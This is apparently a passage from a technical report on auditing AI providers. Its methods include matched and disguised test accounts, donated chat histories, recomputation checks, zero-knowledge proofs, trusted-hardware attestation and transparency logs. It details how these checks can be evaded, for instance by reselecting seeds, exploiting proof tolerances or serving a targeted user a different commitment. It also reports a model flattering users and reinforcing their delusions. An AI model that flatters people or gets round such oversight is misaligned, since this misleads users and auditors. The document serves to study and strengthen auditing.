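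Choosing questions carefully does not always help, however. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) considered a provider that changes its model after the audit but keeps its answers to the audited questions the same, in case the auditor asks again. If the new model can fit any pattern of answers, keeping those answers fixed does not restrict how it answers other questions. They proved that no way of choosing questions is then better than picking them at random.

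The difference between two groups' approval rates can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a span of 2. If the audit covered 10% of all possible questions about each group, the difference after the switch could still lie anywhere within a span of 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8. No audit could cover close to 10% of the questions people might ask a chatbot. The auditor's best protection is to repeat the audit at unannounced times with new questions.

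### Cross-checking the audit channel against ordinary access

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend checking for manipulation by comparing the audit channel's answers with those that ordinary users get. In their income simulation, an auditor with 750 queries detected the manipulation 70% of the time when it used 127 of them for this comparison. When it used about 340, it detected the manipulation every time but had fewer queries left for measuring unfairness.

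The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In the simulation, the ordinary service didn't record gender, so the auditor guessed it from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. Even an honest provider would therefore produce some mismatches, and the auditor has to know how many to expect without relying on the provider's estimate. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a provider could otherwise exaggerate the normal mismatch rate to hide its tampering.

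The normal mismatch between a chatbot's app and its API can be large. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both routes between March and May 2026. They turned off memory, used a new chat for every question and sent each question through the app and the API within seconds. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On one set of common-sense puzzles, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API. Adding publicly circulated system prompts hardly reduced the differences in accuracy. The researchers don't allege that anyone tampered with the answers.

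The gap between API and app behaviour can also change direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. OpenAI's documentation described the API versions they used as a way to evaluate the models in ChatGPT, so this API access was much like an official audit channel. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. When the team tested the same API endpoint two months apart, its behaviour reversed. The API requests also went through OpenRouter, which may have contributed to the differences.

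A mismatch between the answers from the audit channel and the app is weak evidence of deception. The evidence is stronger if the answers match on neutral questions and differ only on the subject of the audit, although a safety filter present only in the app or only in the audit channel could produce the same pattern.

Cross-checking also assumes that the provider doesn't recognise the auditor's ordinary accounts. Auditors can make recognition harder by disguising the accounts and asking questions that resemble real ones. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that suits this approach because it sends each prompt only once and works with ordinary user questions. To check for recognition, the auditor can send the same questions from obvious test accounts and disguised ones. A reliable difference in the answers suggests that the provider treats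 recognised tests differently. If there is no difference, the provider may still have recognised both sets of accounts.

Realistic testing is slow. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid burdening the companies and setting off their bot detection. At that rate, a loan audit with 700 questions from each of two districts would take 28 hours. If the auditor hid each test question among nine ordinary ones, the audit would take nearly 12 days. Research assistants working with Kirgis and colleagues copied messages into ChatGPT by hand, and the whole study covered 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

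### Answers donated by real users

Past conversations avoid the problem of recognition, because the provider answered them before anyone asked for them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use ChatGPT through histories donated by 300 people, who had requested them using their right of access under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The donations contain about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Participants received $5 for their conversations and $2 for completing a survey, so the basic payments came to only $2,100. The files also record which model answered, so an auditor could compare the models that different users received.

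Comparable conversations are hard to find because real users seldom ask exactly the same question, and their earlier messages affect the answer. Donors also aren't typical users. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and 61% of their participants were men. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) kept only 145 of 553 donated conversations with companion chatbots after removing role-play and very short exchanges. The transcripts didn't record how users or companies had configured the chatbots, so configuration could explain differences between transcripts.

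Auditors can send donated questions through the audit channel and compare the new answers with the originals. They have to do this soon after the original conversation, before the model changes, and reproduce any memory or earlier messages that could have affected the answer. Alternatively, volunteers can ask set questions from their own accounts, as in the Instacart study. This makes the answers comparable, but the provider can more easily recognise a test when many identical questions arrive at once.

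Donations also expose donors to serious privacy risks. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used ChatGPT histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Software removed names, places and phone numbers as the files arrived, but an AI model still found personal health information in 21.31% of the 179,057 conversations analysed, and it rated 3.62% as a high or extreme privacy risk. Redaction can also remove details an audit needs. To test whether people in a poor district get worse advice, for example, the auditor needs to know where each donor lives. One solution is to store that attribute separately, as a broad category, and delete the conversations when the study ends.

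Donated records can be manipulated. The provider produces the exported files, so donors should check some of them against screenshots or copies they saved at the time. A provider could also recruit people to donate misleading records. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) addresses a similar threat, an auditor who secretly works with the company, and points out that most defences assume auditors are honest. When several auditors pool their results, taking the median limits any one auditor's influence, but such methods become less reliable when honest auditors' data differ widely.

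### What a clean result means

If the provider may have recognised the test, a clean result shows only that the provider gave acceptable answers to the test accounts, on those questions, at that time. After 1,000 clean requests, the auditor can put an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of altered answers, but that limit applies only to traffic that the provider treats the same way as the auditor's, which may not include other customers' requests.

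To draw conclusions about customers, the auditor has to add an assumption and should state it alongside the result. With unannounced accounts, the auditor assumes that the provider couldn't tell them from real ones. With donated conversations, the auditor assumes that the records are genuine and that the donors resemble the people of interest. A clean result is more convincing if the audit channel, unannounced accounts and older donated conversations all agree, because to fake it the provider would have had to deceive the auditor in several ways.

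Realistic tests also make large-scale cheating less profitable. A provider that can't reliably distinguish tests from customers has to serve many customers properly to avoid being caught. *AgentProv* makes this point about model substitution, where each answer from the genuine model reduces the provider's savings.

This protection doesn't work against a provider that targets a few known people, because the provider only needs to recognise those people. Even perfectly disguised test accounts would get unaltered answers, so the auditor would need answers from the targets' own accounts.

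## Checking a single answer by recomputation or proof

Someone who suspects that a provider has singled them out may have only one suspicious answer, which is too little for a statistical test to be of much use. Two other methods check whether the answer came from the computation the provider claims to have run. A verifier with a copy of the model can repeat the computation, or the provider can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the computation correctly.

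### Why rerunning a request gives different text

The obvious check, sending the same request again and comparing the text, can fail even at temperature 0, as the Richard Feynman test showed. This happens because rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In a language model the differences are tiny, and they change the text only where two tokens are nearly tied.

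The order depends partly on batch size and is set by the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines pointed out that this process is deterministic. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return the same answers both times, but no user controls what other people send.

Hardware and software matter too, because different GPUs and program versions add numbers in different orders. Some models contain many specialised parts called experts and send each token to only a few of them. When an expert is full, other users' tokens can affect which expert processes your token.

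### What deterministic software has changed

In September 2025 Thinking Machines published the batch-invariant kernels behind its 1,000 identical answers. In its speed test, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds with an improved version of the kernels and 26 seconds on an ordinary server. Two open-source model-serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted the approach. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's version is about 34% slower than normal on average. SGLang also lets the user set a random seed, a number that fixes all the random draws in an answer, so answers are repeatable even at temperatures above 0.

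The slowdown discouraged companies from using deterministic inference for ordinary customers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for a deterministic answer could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels. Later work has reduced the slowdown. The developer DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant kernels and described the overhead as negligible in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the ordinary kernels but pads every batch to the same shape. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the size and shape of batches only for the runs that someone wants to compare.

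Besides changing the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse work stored from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang still give identical results under these changes, comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched every time, but on Gemma 3 4B all four produced mismatches in every kind of test. The team then built its own server program, Vosti, and formally verified that it avoids these differences. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The guarantee covers one GPU with a fixed setup, and doesn't extend to a different type of GPU or a new version of the compiler.

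If a provider offered such a mode and let users choose the seed, comparing matched accounts would be a much more powerful test, because two accounts that sent the same text with the same seed should get identical answers. A single mismatch would show that something other than chance differed, though the cause might be a software update rather than a hidden instruction. A match would not show that the provider ran the right model, since, as Qin and colleagues note, a program that returned only zeros would also be deterministic.

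### Recomputing with the same random numbers

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check that tolerates rounding differences, so the provider doesn't need deterministic software. Their method, Token-DiFR, depends on how many servers make their random choices. The server takes each candidate token's score, ℓ_i, draws a random number g_i for it from a particular bell-like distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the largest total

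ℓ_i + T · g_i

where T is the temperature. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers and so predict the choice.

To check an answer, the verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model. The copy can process all the tokens at once, which is typically three to five times faster than writing them. At each position, the verifier finds the token that should have won, t̂, and compares it with the token the provider returned, t*:

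δ = (ℓ_t̂ + T · g_t̂) − (ℓ_t* + T · g_t*)

If the tokens match, δ is zero. The verifier caps very large values, averages δ over the answer and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs.

Suppose a user asks the model whether it recommends a payday loan. "Yes" has a score of 5.0 and "no" has 4.0, so at temperature 1 the model outputs "yes" 73% of the time. For this request, the seed produces random numbers of 0.3 for "yes" and 1.6 for "no". Adding these to the scores gives 5.3 and 5.6, so the answer should be "no". If the provider returned "yes", δ would be 0.3, the gap between the two totals. A test that ignores the seed would not flag this answer, since "yes" is the likelier word. But a δ of 0.3 is suspicious, because in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B only about one token in 1,000 had a δ above 0.15.

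The seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier can measure how surprising the tokens are on average, but a provider can adjust a cheaper model's temperature until that average matches what the verifier expects. In experiments with this attack, tests based on average surprise did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR remained accurate.

The researchers tested three open-weight models with 2,000 prompts on different GPUs and setups. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched the verifier's prediction. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three to check. Each number is an AUC, the probability that a sample from the altered system scores higher than one from an honest system. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The cache holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

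| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.695 | 0.983 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

One answer of 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, is therefore enough to detect 4-bit weights, with an AUC above 0.999. An auditor who can accept very few false alarms needs more text. For false-alarm rates below 1%, the AUC was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 at 1,000. Subtler changes take thousands of tokens to detect, because an altered model usually picks the same tokens as the original, so the test judges a batch of answers instead of one.

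### A single changed word

Biased advice may depend on one word. Suppose a provider forces the model to name a particular lender and then lets it continue normally. When the verifier runs its own copy of the model on the answer, only the lender's name stands out, because the text after it is consistent with what the model would normally write given that name.

A single token that the verifier's copy of the model rules out completely isn't enough to prove anything. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the copy would have ruled out about 0.04% of the tokens. If these tokens occur independently, about one honest 300-token answer in nine contains at least one. Such a token at the crucial point in one answer is a reason to investigate, and the same token in several answers is much stronger evidence.

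A hidden instruction can leave more traces, because it can affect every token in the answer. The check won't detect an instruction that has no effect on the particular answer being checked.

The check also depends on who chooses the seed. In the loan example, a provider that wanted to give one customer a "no" could try new seeds until the model produced one, which would take about four attempts on average. It could then report that seed, and the answer would pass the check. To prevent this, either the customer has to choose the seed or the provider has to commit to one before it sees the question.

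### Who can recompute an answer

The verifier needs the model's weights, the exact text the model received, including any hidden prompt and memory, and the seed. With an open-weight model, a customer can get the weights and sometimes the text and seed too. The provider must let customers set the seed and must disclose how its software uses it. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a model by having a smaller one draft the text. Speculative decoding may need its own version of the check.

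At temperature 0 there are no random draws, so the check doesn't need a seed. In November 2025 the team checked five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, although its version of the same model had failed an independent test in 2024. SiliconFlow's resembled those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A change in the hidden prompt can therefore affect the score, but you can't tell from the score alone whether the prompt or the weights caused the difference. A dishonest provider could also run the proper model only for requests at temperature 0, which ordinary customers seldom send.

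The team's second method, Activation-DiFR, needs far less text. The provider records some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to each token, and compresses them into a short fingerprint. If a is the list of activations and P is a random matrix that both sides know, the fingerprint is

f = P · a

The verifier recomputes the fingerprint with a trusted copy of the model and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. The provider can't rely on two different tokens happening to match, so even small errors show up quickly. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999.

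Activation-DiFR needs no seed, but the provider has to change its software to record the fingerprints. It also can't show that the model chose the words, because a provider could write biased advice by hand, run the proper model over the text and send the correct fingerprints. Producing the fingerprints requires running the expensive model, so the method is useful against a provider that wants to save money, but much less useful against one that is willing to pay to run the model and still give a misleading answer.

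Customers of a closed-weight model can't use either method themselves. The verifier has to be the provider or someone the provider trusts with its weights and hidden prompts, and will also see the customer's conversation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate verification server with its own hardware and software. The server is designed to catch an intruder smuggling a model's weights out in its answers, but it could also detect an intruder altering answers for one victim. For that, it would need its own trusted copy of the hidden prompt, since otherwise it would repeat the computation with the intruder's version.

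Providers have their own reasons to run such a check, such as catching bugs. Karvonen and colleagues cite one at Anthropic that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and went undetected for weeks. But a customer who suspects the provider would gain little from the provider's own check and would need an independent verifier that both sides trusted.

### Replacing the trusted verifier with a proof

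A cryptographic proof can replace the verifier, so that no one outside the provider sees the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights and settings without revealing them, much like the digest in an oblivious audit. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the answer. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the fact that the committed model produced the answer.

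Until recently, proofs took too much computation to be practical. A full proof covers every step of the original computation, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical overhead at 1,000 times that computation or more. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days if every token needed its own proof. FlashProve, a 2026 system, can handle a 400-billion-parameter model and takes about 72 times as long per GPU as an efficient server takes to process the same text.

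Most of these systems also prove a different computation from the one the model runs, because they replace its rounded decimals with whole numbers, which are easier to handle in a proof. In one such system, the whole-number version had the same most likely next token as the original only about 85% of the time. If the two versions produce different tokens, an honest provider can't prove the answer it sent.

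Anchuri and colleagues reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the computation. The provider commits to all the internal values it calculated. The verifier picks one value at the output and checks that it follows from the committed weights and the values that fed into it. The verifier then picks one of those earlier values at random and repeats the process until it reaches the input. Checking isolated values at random would not work as well, because the differences between two models tend to appear only in the later layers.

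This method suits open-weight models best because it reveals internal values and weights along the path. It can only be expected to detect a model that behaves substantially differently from the one promised. The path also ends at the input, so the verifier has to know the input, including any hidden prompt.

### How FlashProve-Next works

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, November 2026) combines random checks with zero-knowledge proofs for closed-weight models. It covers the model as the server runs it, including rounding. Its public commitment, called model_id, fixes the weights and their precision, the hidden prompts and templates, the rules for inserting hidden text, the sampling rule and its secret key, and the rules for when an answer stops.

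1. The provider publishes model_id once, along with a proof that the commitment is well formed.
2. The server answers the request as usual and records the numbers going into and out of each operation. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, this slowed the server by between 1% and 13%.
3. After the answer is finished, the provider commits to the record and to the answer.
4. A random draw selects some of the operations and some of the generated tokens.
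5. The provider proves that each selected operation is correct to within normal rounding error and that each selected token obeys the sampling rule.
6. The customer checks the proof on an ordinary processor.

Step 5 recalculates each operation from the inputs the server recorded for it, so rounding errors don't build up from one operation to the next. The provider states in advance how much rounding error its software can produce, but even an honest provider can exceed that limit. With a common default setting in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, three quarters of the results for certain operations in one small model exceeded it. Changing that setting and calculating the final scores more precisely reduced speed by between 1% and 3%. With suitable settings, Song found no false rejections in millions of test calculations.

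If half the work is wrong, 51 random checks will all miss it with probability 0.5⁵¹, or about one in 2 × 10¹⁵. The probability is set this low because a provider could keep preparing new proofs until the checks missed the errors. Even after about a billion attempts, a provider that got half the work wrong would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The system makes 51 checks on the processing of the prompt, 51 on the computation behind the answer and 51 on the choice of tokens, or 153 in all. The prompt and the answer need separate checks because a 500-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt accounts for only about 5% of the computation. If the checks covered both together, a provider could use a cheaper model for the entire answer and still get far less than half the total work wrong.

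In that mode, the customer or auditor supplies the random number that selects the checks. A stricter mode needs no outside random number, so anyone can verify the proof later, but it requires 315 checks.

The system's main test used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The model took 5.5 seconds to write an answer. Generating the proof took 450 seconds on a GPU, or about 570 seconds including preparation, which is about 103 times as long as writing the answer. The proof was 8 megabytes, and checking it took 10.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. Song also reports a verification time of about 10 milliseconds, but that was for a small test computation, and the fast verification program can't yet check complete answers.

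Nobody has yet shown that this works for closed-weight models as large as the ones people use every day. The largest complete answers Song proved came from a 4-billion-parameter model, and those proofs used too few checks to give the full guarantee. Song has verified much of the mathematics by computer, but not the link between the theorems and the program that builds the proofs, or the full zero-knowledge claim for the latest version.

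To keep costs manageable, Song suggests that the provider commit to every answer but prove only about 1% of them, selected at random. This would catch a provider that regularly used a cheaper model. But if a journalist received ten altered answers, there would be only about a 10% chance that any of them was selected. Letting customers choose which answers to challenge would help the journalist more, provided the provider kept its records long enough.

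### What the tolerance lets through

The guarantee applies only if at least half the computation or half the tokens are wrong, so a provider could get slightly less than half wrong in every answer and still pass. Song chose this limit because the usual ways of saving money, such as using a smaller model or lower precision, affect nearly all the computation. A limit of 10% would require 2,073 checks and make the stricter mode about 6.6 times as expensive.

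Someone trying to influence a customer may need to change much less. If one token in a 300-token answer breaks the sampling rule, 51 random checks have only about a 16% chance of including it. A steering vector might make 4% of the computation wrong, which the 102 checks on computation would catch more than 98% of the time. But a provider that could keep making new proofs would need only about 64 attempts to get one through. The customer can prevent these retries by saving the provider's commitment from step 3 before releasing the random number that selects the checks.

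The provider can also select among random answers without breaking any rule. The random choices in an answer depend partly on a number that the provider's server draws, and Song acknowledges that the system doesn't stop a provider from redrawing that number until it gets an answer it likes. The committed model would have produced each of those answers, so the proof would be valid.

The proof doesn't cover every part of a served system. It doesn't show that results from a web search or another external tool were true. A separate safety classifier can also block a request before the main model runs, and the empty answer passes the check if the provider gives a public reason code. A provider could therefore refuse certain customers more often without failing a check. To rule this out, the provider would have to commit to the classifier and prove its decisions as well.

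### What a shared commitment adds

Proofs are most useful against targeting when every customer checks against the same model_id. Suppose a provider secretly adds an instruction to one journalist's system prompt. It can't produce a valid proof for the journalist's answer, because the proof for every answer must use the whole committed prompt. The 50% tolerance therefore doesn't help the provider. In Song's tests, the verifier rejected all 13 attempts at cheating, including a changed hidden prompt, an edited answer and a model with 4-bit weights.

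A shared commitment also helps against fairwashing, Anchuri and colleagues' term for a provider behaving well only for auditors. If the auditor and the customer both hold valid proofs against the same model_id, the provider can't have used a different model for most of either computation. The auditor's findings about the committed system then apply to the customer too, within the limits of the proof.

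But the committed system may treat people differently. A hidden prompt could include an instruction to recommend a particular lender to anyone who mentions living in a poor district. Everyone's answers would follow the same committed prompt, so every proof would be valid. Customers couldn't read the instruction, because the proof is designed to keep it secret. The weights could contain a similar bias, introduced deliberately or by ordinary training. An internal tool could also pass account data to the model, and the proof would show only that the model had used the tool's result.

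Matched accounts are therefore still needed to find out how the committed system treats different people. Alternatively, the provider could let an independent inspector read the hidden prompt and confirm that it matches model_id. The inspector would need to do this only once per version, and the proofs would show that later answers used the same prompt.

The provider could also give the journalist a different model_id that commits to the altered prompt. All the journalist's proofs would then be valid, and the journalist could detect the deception only by comparing that model_id with other customers', for example through a public log.

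## Attesting that every user gets the same model

Cryptographic proofs are still too slow for everyday use, but trusted hardware can provide similar assurance much faster. A chip in the provider's server signs a statement of what software the server runs, and the user's device checks that statement before sending anything. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) cites tests on Intel hardware in which this protection slowed Llama 2 by less than 10%. However, the user has to trust the company that made the chip.

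### How a device checks a server

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the operating system and its administrators can't read or alter. The signed statement it produces is an attestation, which Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write as

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

where sk is a secret key that never leaves the chip. The check works as follows:

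1. The chip's maker vouches for the public key that matches the chip's secret key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads, a short code that changes if even one bit of the software does. This hash is the measurement.
3. The user's device sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
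4. The chip signs the measurement and the nonce together.
5. The device checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with a published value.
6. If everything matches, the device encrypts the request so that only that machine can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Without the nonce, a provider could save a statement from an honest server and replay it from an altered one. Even with the nonce, it could pass on a fresh statement from an honest server while a different server answered. To prevent this, the signed statement includes the key the device will use to encrypt its request.

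The small company sol pbc does all this for its journal app, solstone, as jer and extro explain in *confidential processing* (2026). The app checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what the machine booted, and separate evidence from the NVIDIA graphics processor. The server then signs a value derived from the live connection, which shows that the connection ends inside the machine the app just checked.

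A measurement describes the software a machine started with, but flaws in that software can let someone change its behaviour later. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an attack on NEAR AI, which serves models on trusted hardware. NEAR AI used SGLang, whose function for updating a model's weights can also run code sent to it, and had set no password on SGLang's administrative functions. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker reached one of these functions through a flaw in NEAR AI's own software and ran malicious code. The measurement would have looked normal, because the machine had started with the published software. A provider could deliberately leave a similar function open and use it to swap the model after the check.

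### What the measurement has to cover

Hashing the weights is not enough to show that a provider treats all users equally, because any other part of the served system could differ between users.

| Component | What to measure | What a provider could do if it were left out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The weight files, at the precision in use | Run a smaller or quantised model on some servers |
| Adapters and steering vectors | Every file, and the rule for applying it | Change the model's behaviour for one account |
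| System prompt | The full text, and the rules for inserting memory and account data | Add an instruction to one customer's prompt |
| Filters | The classifiers, their thresholds and what happens to flagged requests | Refuse one group more often |
| Router | Its rules and the list of servers it can use | Send chosen users to a different model |
| Serving software | The program, sampling settings and reasoning limits | Give some users less computation |

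As with a commitment, the hash doesn't reveal the weights, so attestation works for closed-weight models too. But inputs such as the user's messages, saved memories and search results have to vary, so the measurement can cover only the rules for handling them. If the program fetches its system prompt from a database after starting, the measurement also can't show that users get the same prompt, because it stays the same whatever text the database returns.

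Identical software can still contain a rule that singles out one account. To exclude this possibility, either outsiders must be able to inspect the software or the server must not receive the user's identity. The router is the hardest part because it normally runs outside the protected machine and has access to the account behind each request. The provider must either measure the router too or remove the user's identity before the request reaches it.

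### Why the published values need a public log

A published measurement has the same weakness as a published model_id. The provider could tell one journalist's device to accept the measurement of different software that gives slanted advice, and the journalist's check would succeed like everyone else's.

The web had a similar problem. Browsers trust a website's encryption key if a recognised certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. A dishonest or hacked authority could sign a false certificate, which an attacker could use against one victim without anyone else seeing it. Certificate transparency addresses this by recording certificates in public append-only logs, and major browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging. Key transparency is a similar system for messaging apps, where a company could otherwise give one person a false encryption key for a friend.

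A transparency log for AI servers would list every approved measurement, and devices would refuse any server whose measurement was missing. Checking this doesn't require downloading the whole log. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. For four entries,

root = H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)))

To prove that c is in the log, the operator sends H(d) and H(H(a), H(b)), and the device recalculates the root. For a log of a million entries, the operator needs to send only 20 hashes. Deleting or changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who saved an earlier root can demand proof that the current log only adds entries to the earlier one.

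A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one only to the journalist. The logs would have different roots, so the journalist could detect this by comparing roots with another user or with an independent organisation that records them. solstone does not yet have a log. It builds the accepted values into its open-source app, so changing them requires a new release. This protects users only if they can confirm that they all have the same release. jer and extro plan to add a log outside the company's control but have set no date.

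Even a sound log can contain several valid versions at once. In November 2026, sol pbc deployed a new server image to fix two security flaws but kept the old one in use while customers updated their apps, and jer and extro acknowledge that an up-to-date app could reach either image. A provider that knew who was asking could send one customer to the worse version without failing any check. The choice of server therefore must not depend on the user's identity.

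### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple combined attestation, a public log and anonymous routing in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which it introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. One of the five requirements in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* is "non-targetability", meaning an attacker can't target one user's data without attempting to compromise the whole system. Apple wrote the requirement to prevent data theft, but the same obstacles would hinder anyone trying to give one user different answers. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security firm, noted that nobody had applied the idea to machine learning before.

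Apple first has to confirm that a device may use the service without learning which requests it later sends. It does this with blind signatures, which work like signing a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The device picks a token m and a random number r, and sends the signing service

b = m · r^e mod N

where e and N are the service's public numbers and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The service signs b with its secret number d. The result equals m^d · r mod N, and dividing by r leaves m^d, a valid signature on a token the service has never seen. For a toy example, take N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. A device with token 5 and random number 2 sends 7 and gets back 28. Dividing by 2 gives 14, and anyone can check that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The service saw only 7 and 28, so it can't connect them with the 5 and 14 that the device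 uses later. Real tokens use far larger numbers.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) separates a user's identity from their requests in two ways. First, an identity service issues each eligible device a longer-lived token, which the device exchanges for a batch of one-time tokens. Each request carries one of these instead of a login. Second, the device sends the request through a relay run by another company. That company can see the device's internet address but can't read the request, and Apple receives the request without the address.

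Apple's load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, then offers the device a small set of servers that are probably available. The load balancer receives some context for choosing the right model but nothing that identifies the user, so it can't pick special servers for a particular person. The device checks that each server's measurement matches a release in the public log and encrypts the request only for servers that pass.

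Suppose an attacker controls a server that handles one request in 1,000. A journalist would have to send about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance that at least one reached it. The server would process other people's requests too, and could recognise the journalist's only from their contents. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could try to send more traffic to that server, but Apple designed the server selection so that outsiders can test it statistically for bias.

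The servers accept only software that Apple has signed, and administrators have no remote login. Apple publishes the software for every production release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out first. Outsiders may therefore see a release's measurement before they can inspect the software. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers run a release on a Mac, modify it and check that the log is consistent.

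In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still controls which software its devices will accept. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two independent chip makers, so an attacker who compromised only one could not fake the whole check. Apple also keeps an append-only record of all Google hardware in the service. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* said the full protections would arrive gradually during the summer preview.

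### What independent researchers found

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) were the first to reverse-engineer the software that connects Apple devices to PCC. Apple offers no public API for the service, so they turned off security protections on a research Mac and built a chat program to send PCC questions. They ran their tests before the expansion to Google Cloud.

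The program sent each question without any earlier conversation. The researchers found that the answers didn't depend on earlier requests, as they might have if Apple's servers had remembered them. They also repeated selected questions between December 2025 and early March 2026 and got the same results, which suggests that the model didn't change during that time, although Apple and Google had announced a new one in January. All the tests used devices from the researchers' own lab, so they don't show directly that other customers got the same answers.

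In one test, researchers gave a model CVs that differed only in the applicants' names. The model declined to choose between them. When the researchers changed the system prompt to force a choice, it always picked the first CV, whatever the name. This suggests that the names didn't affect its choice, but it doesn't rule out different treatment on other subjects.

The researchers couldn't fully check the software behind these results. Apple publishes the finished programs and some of the source code, but its builds aren't reproducible, so outsiders can't compile the source and confirm that it produces the same programs. They have to study the finished programs instead, without the labels that make code readable. A rule targeting one user would be much harder to find there than in source code.

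The tokens also worked differently from Apple's description. The researchers reused the same "one-time" token two to five times before PCC rejected it. Servers accepted a longer-lived token even after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros. Apple's published source code includes a signature check, but it appeared to be inactive, so someone who had read only the source would have believed that the check was protecting the service.

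Neither flaw reveals who is asking, but a third finding matters more for targeting. Each one-time token is stored with a random value that links it to the device's longer-lived token, and the server that processes the request appears to receive all three. A compromised server could therefore tell which requests came from the same device, even without knowing its owner. If one of those requests contained a name, the server could identify the owner too.

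Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation but didn't change the protocol or the checks. The researchers also hit usage limits that make large independent audits harder. One longer-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, but sending as few as 400 in a row could get the token blocked for a month or two.

### Who else offers attested models

In *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 survey, Ansari found no documentation of attested AI models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Amazon rented out trusted hardware but didn't offer attestation through their model APIs. The survey used documentation saved on 22 May. Ansari concluded that the technology was ready but companies had not built it into their products.

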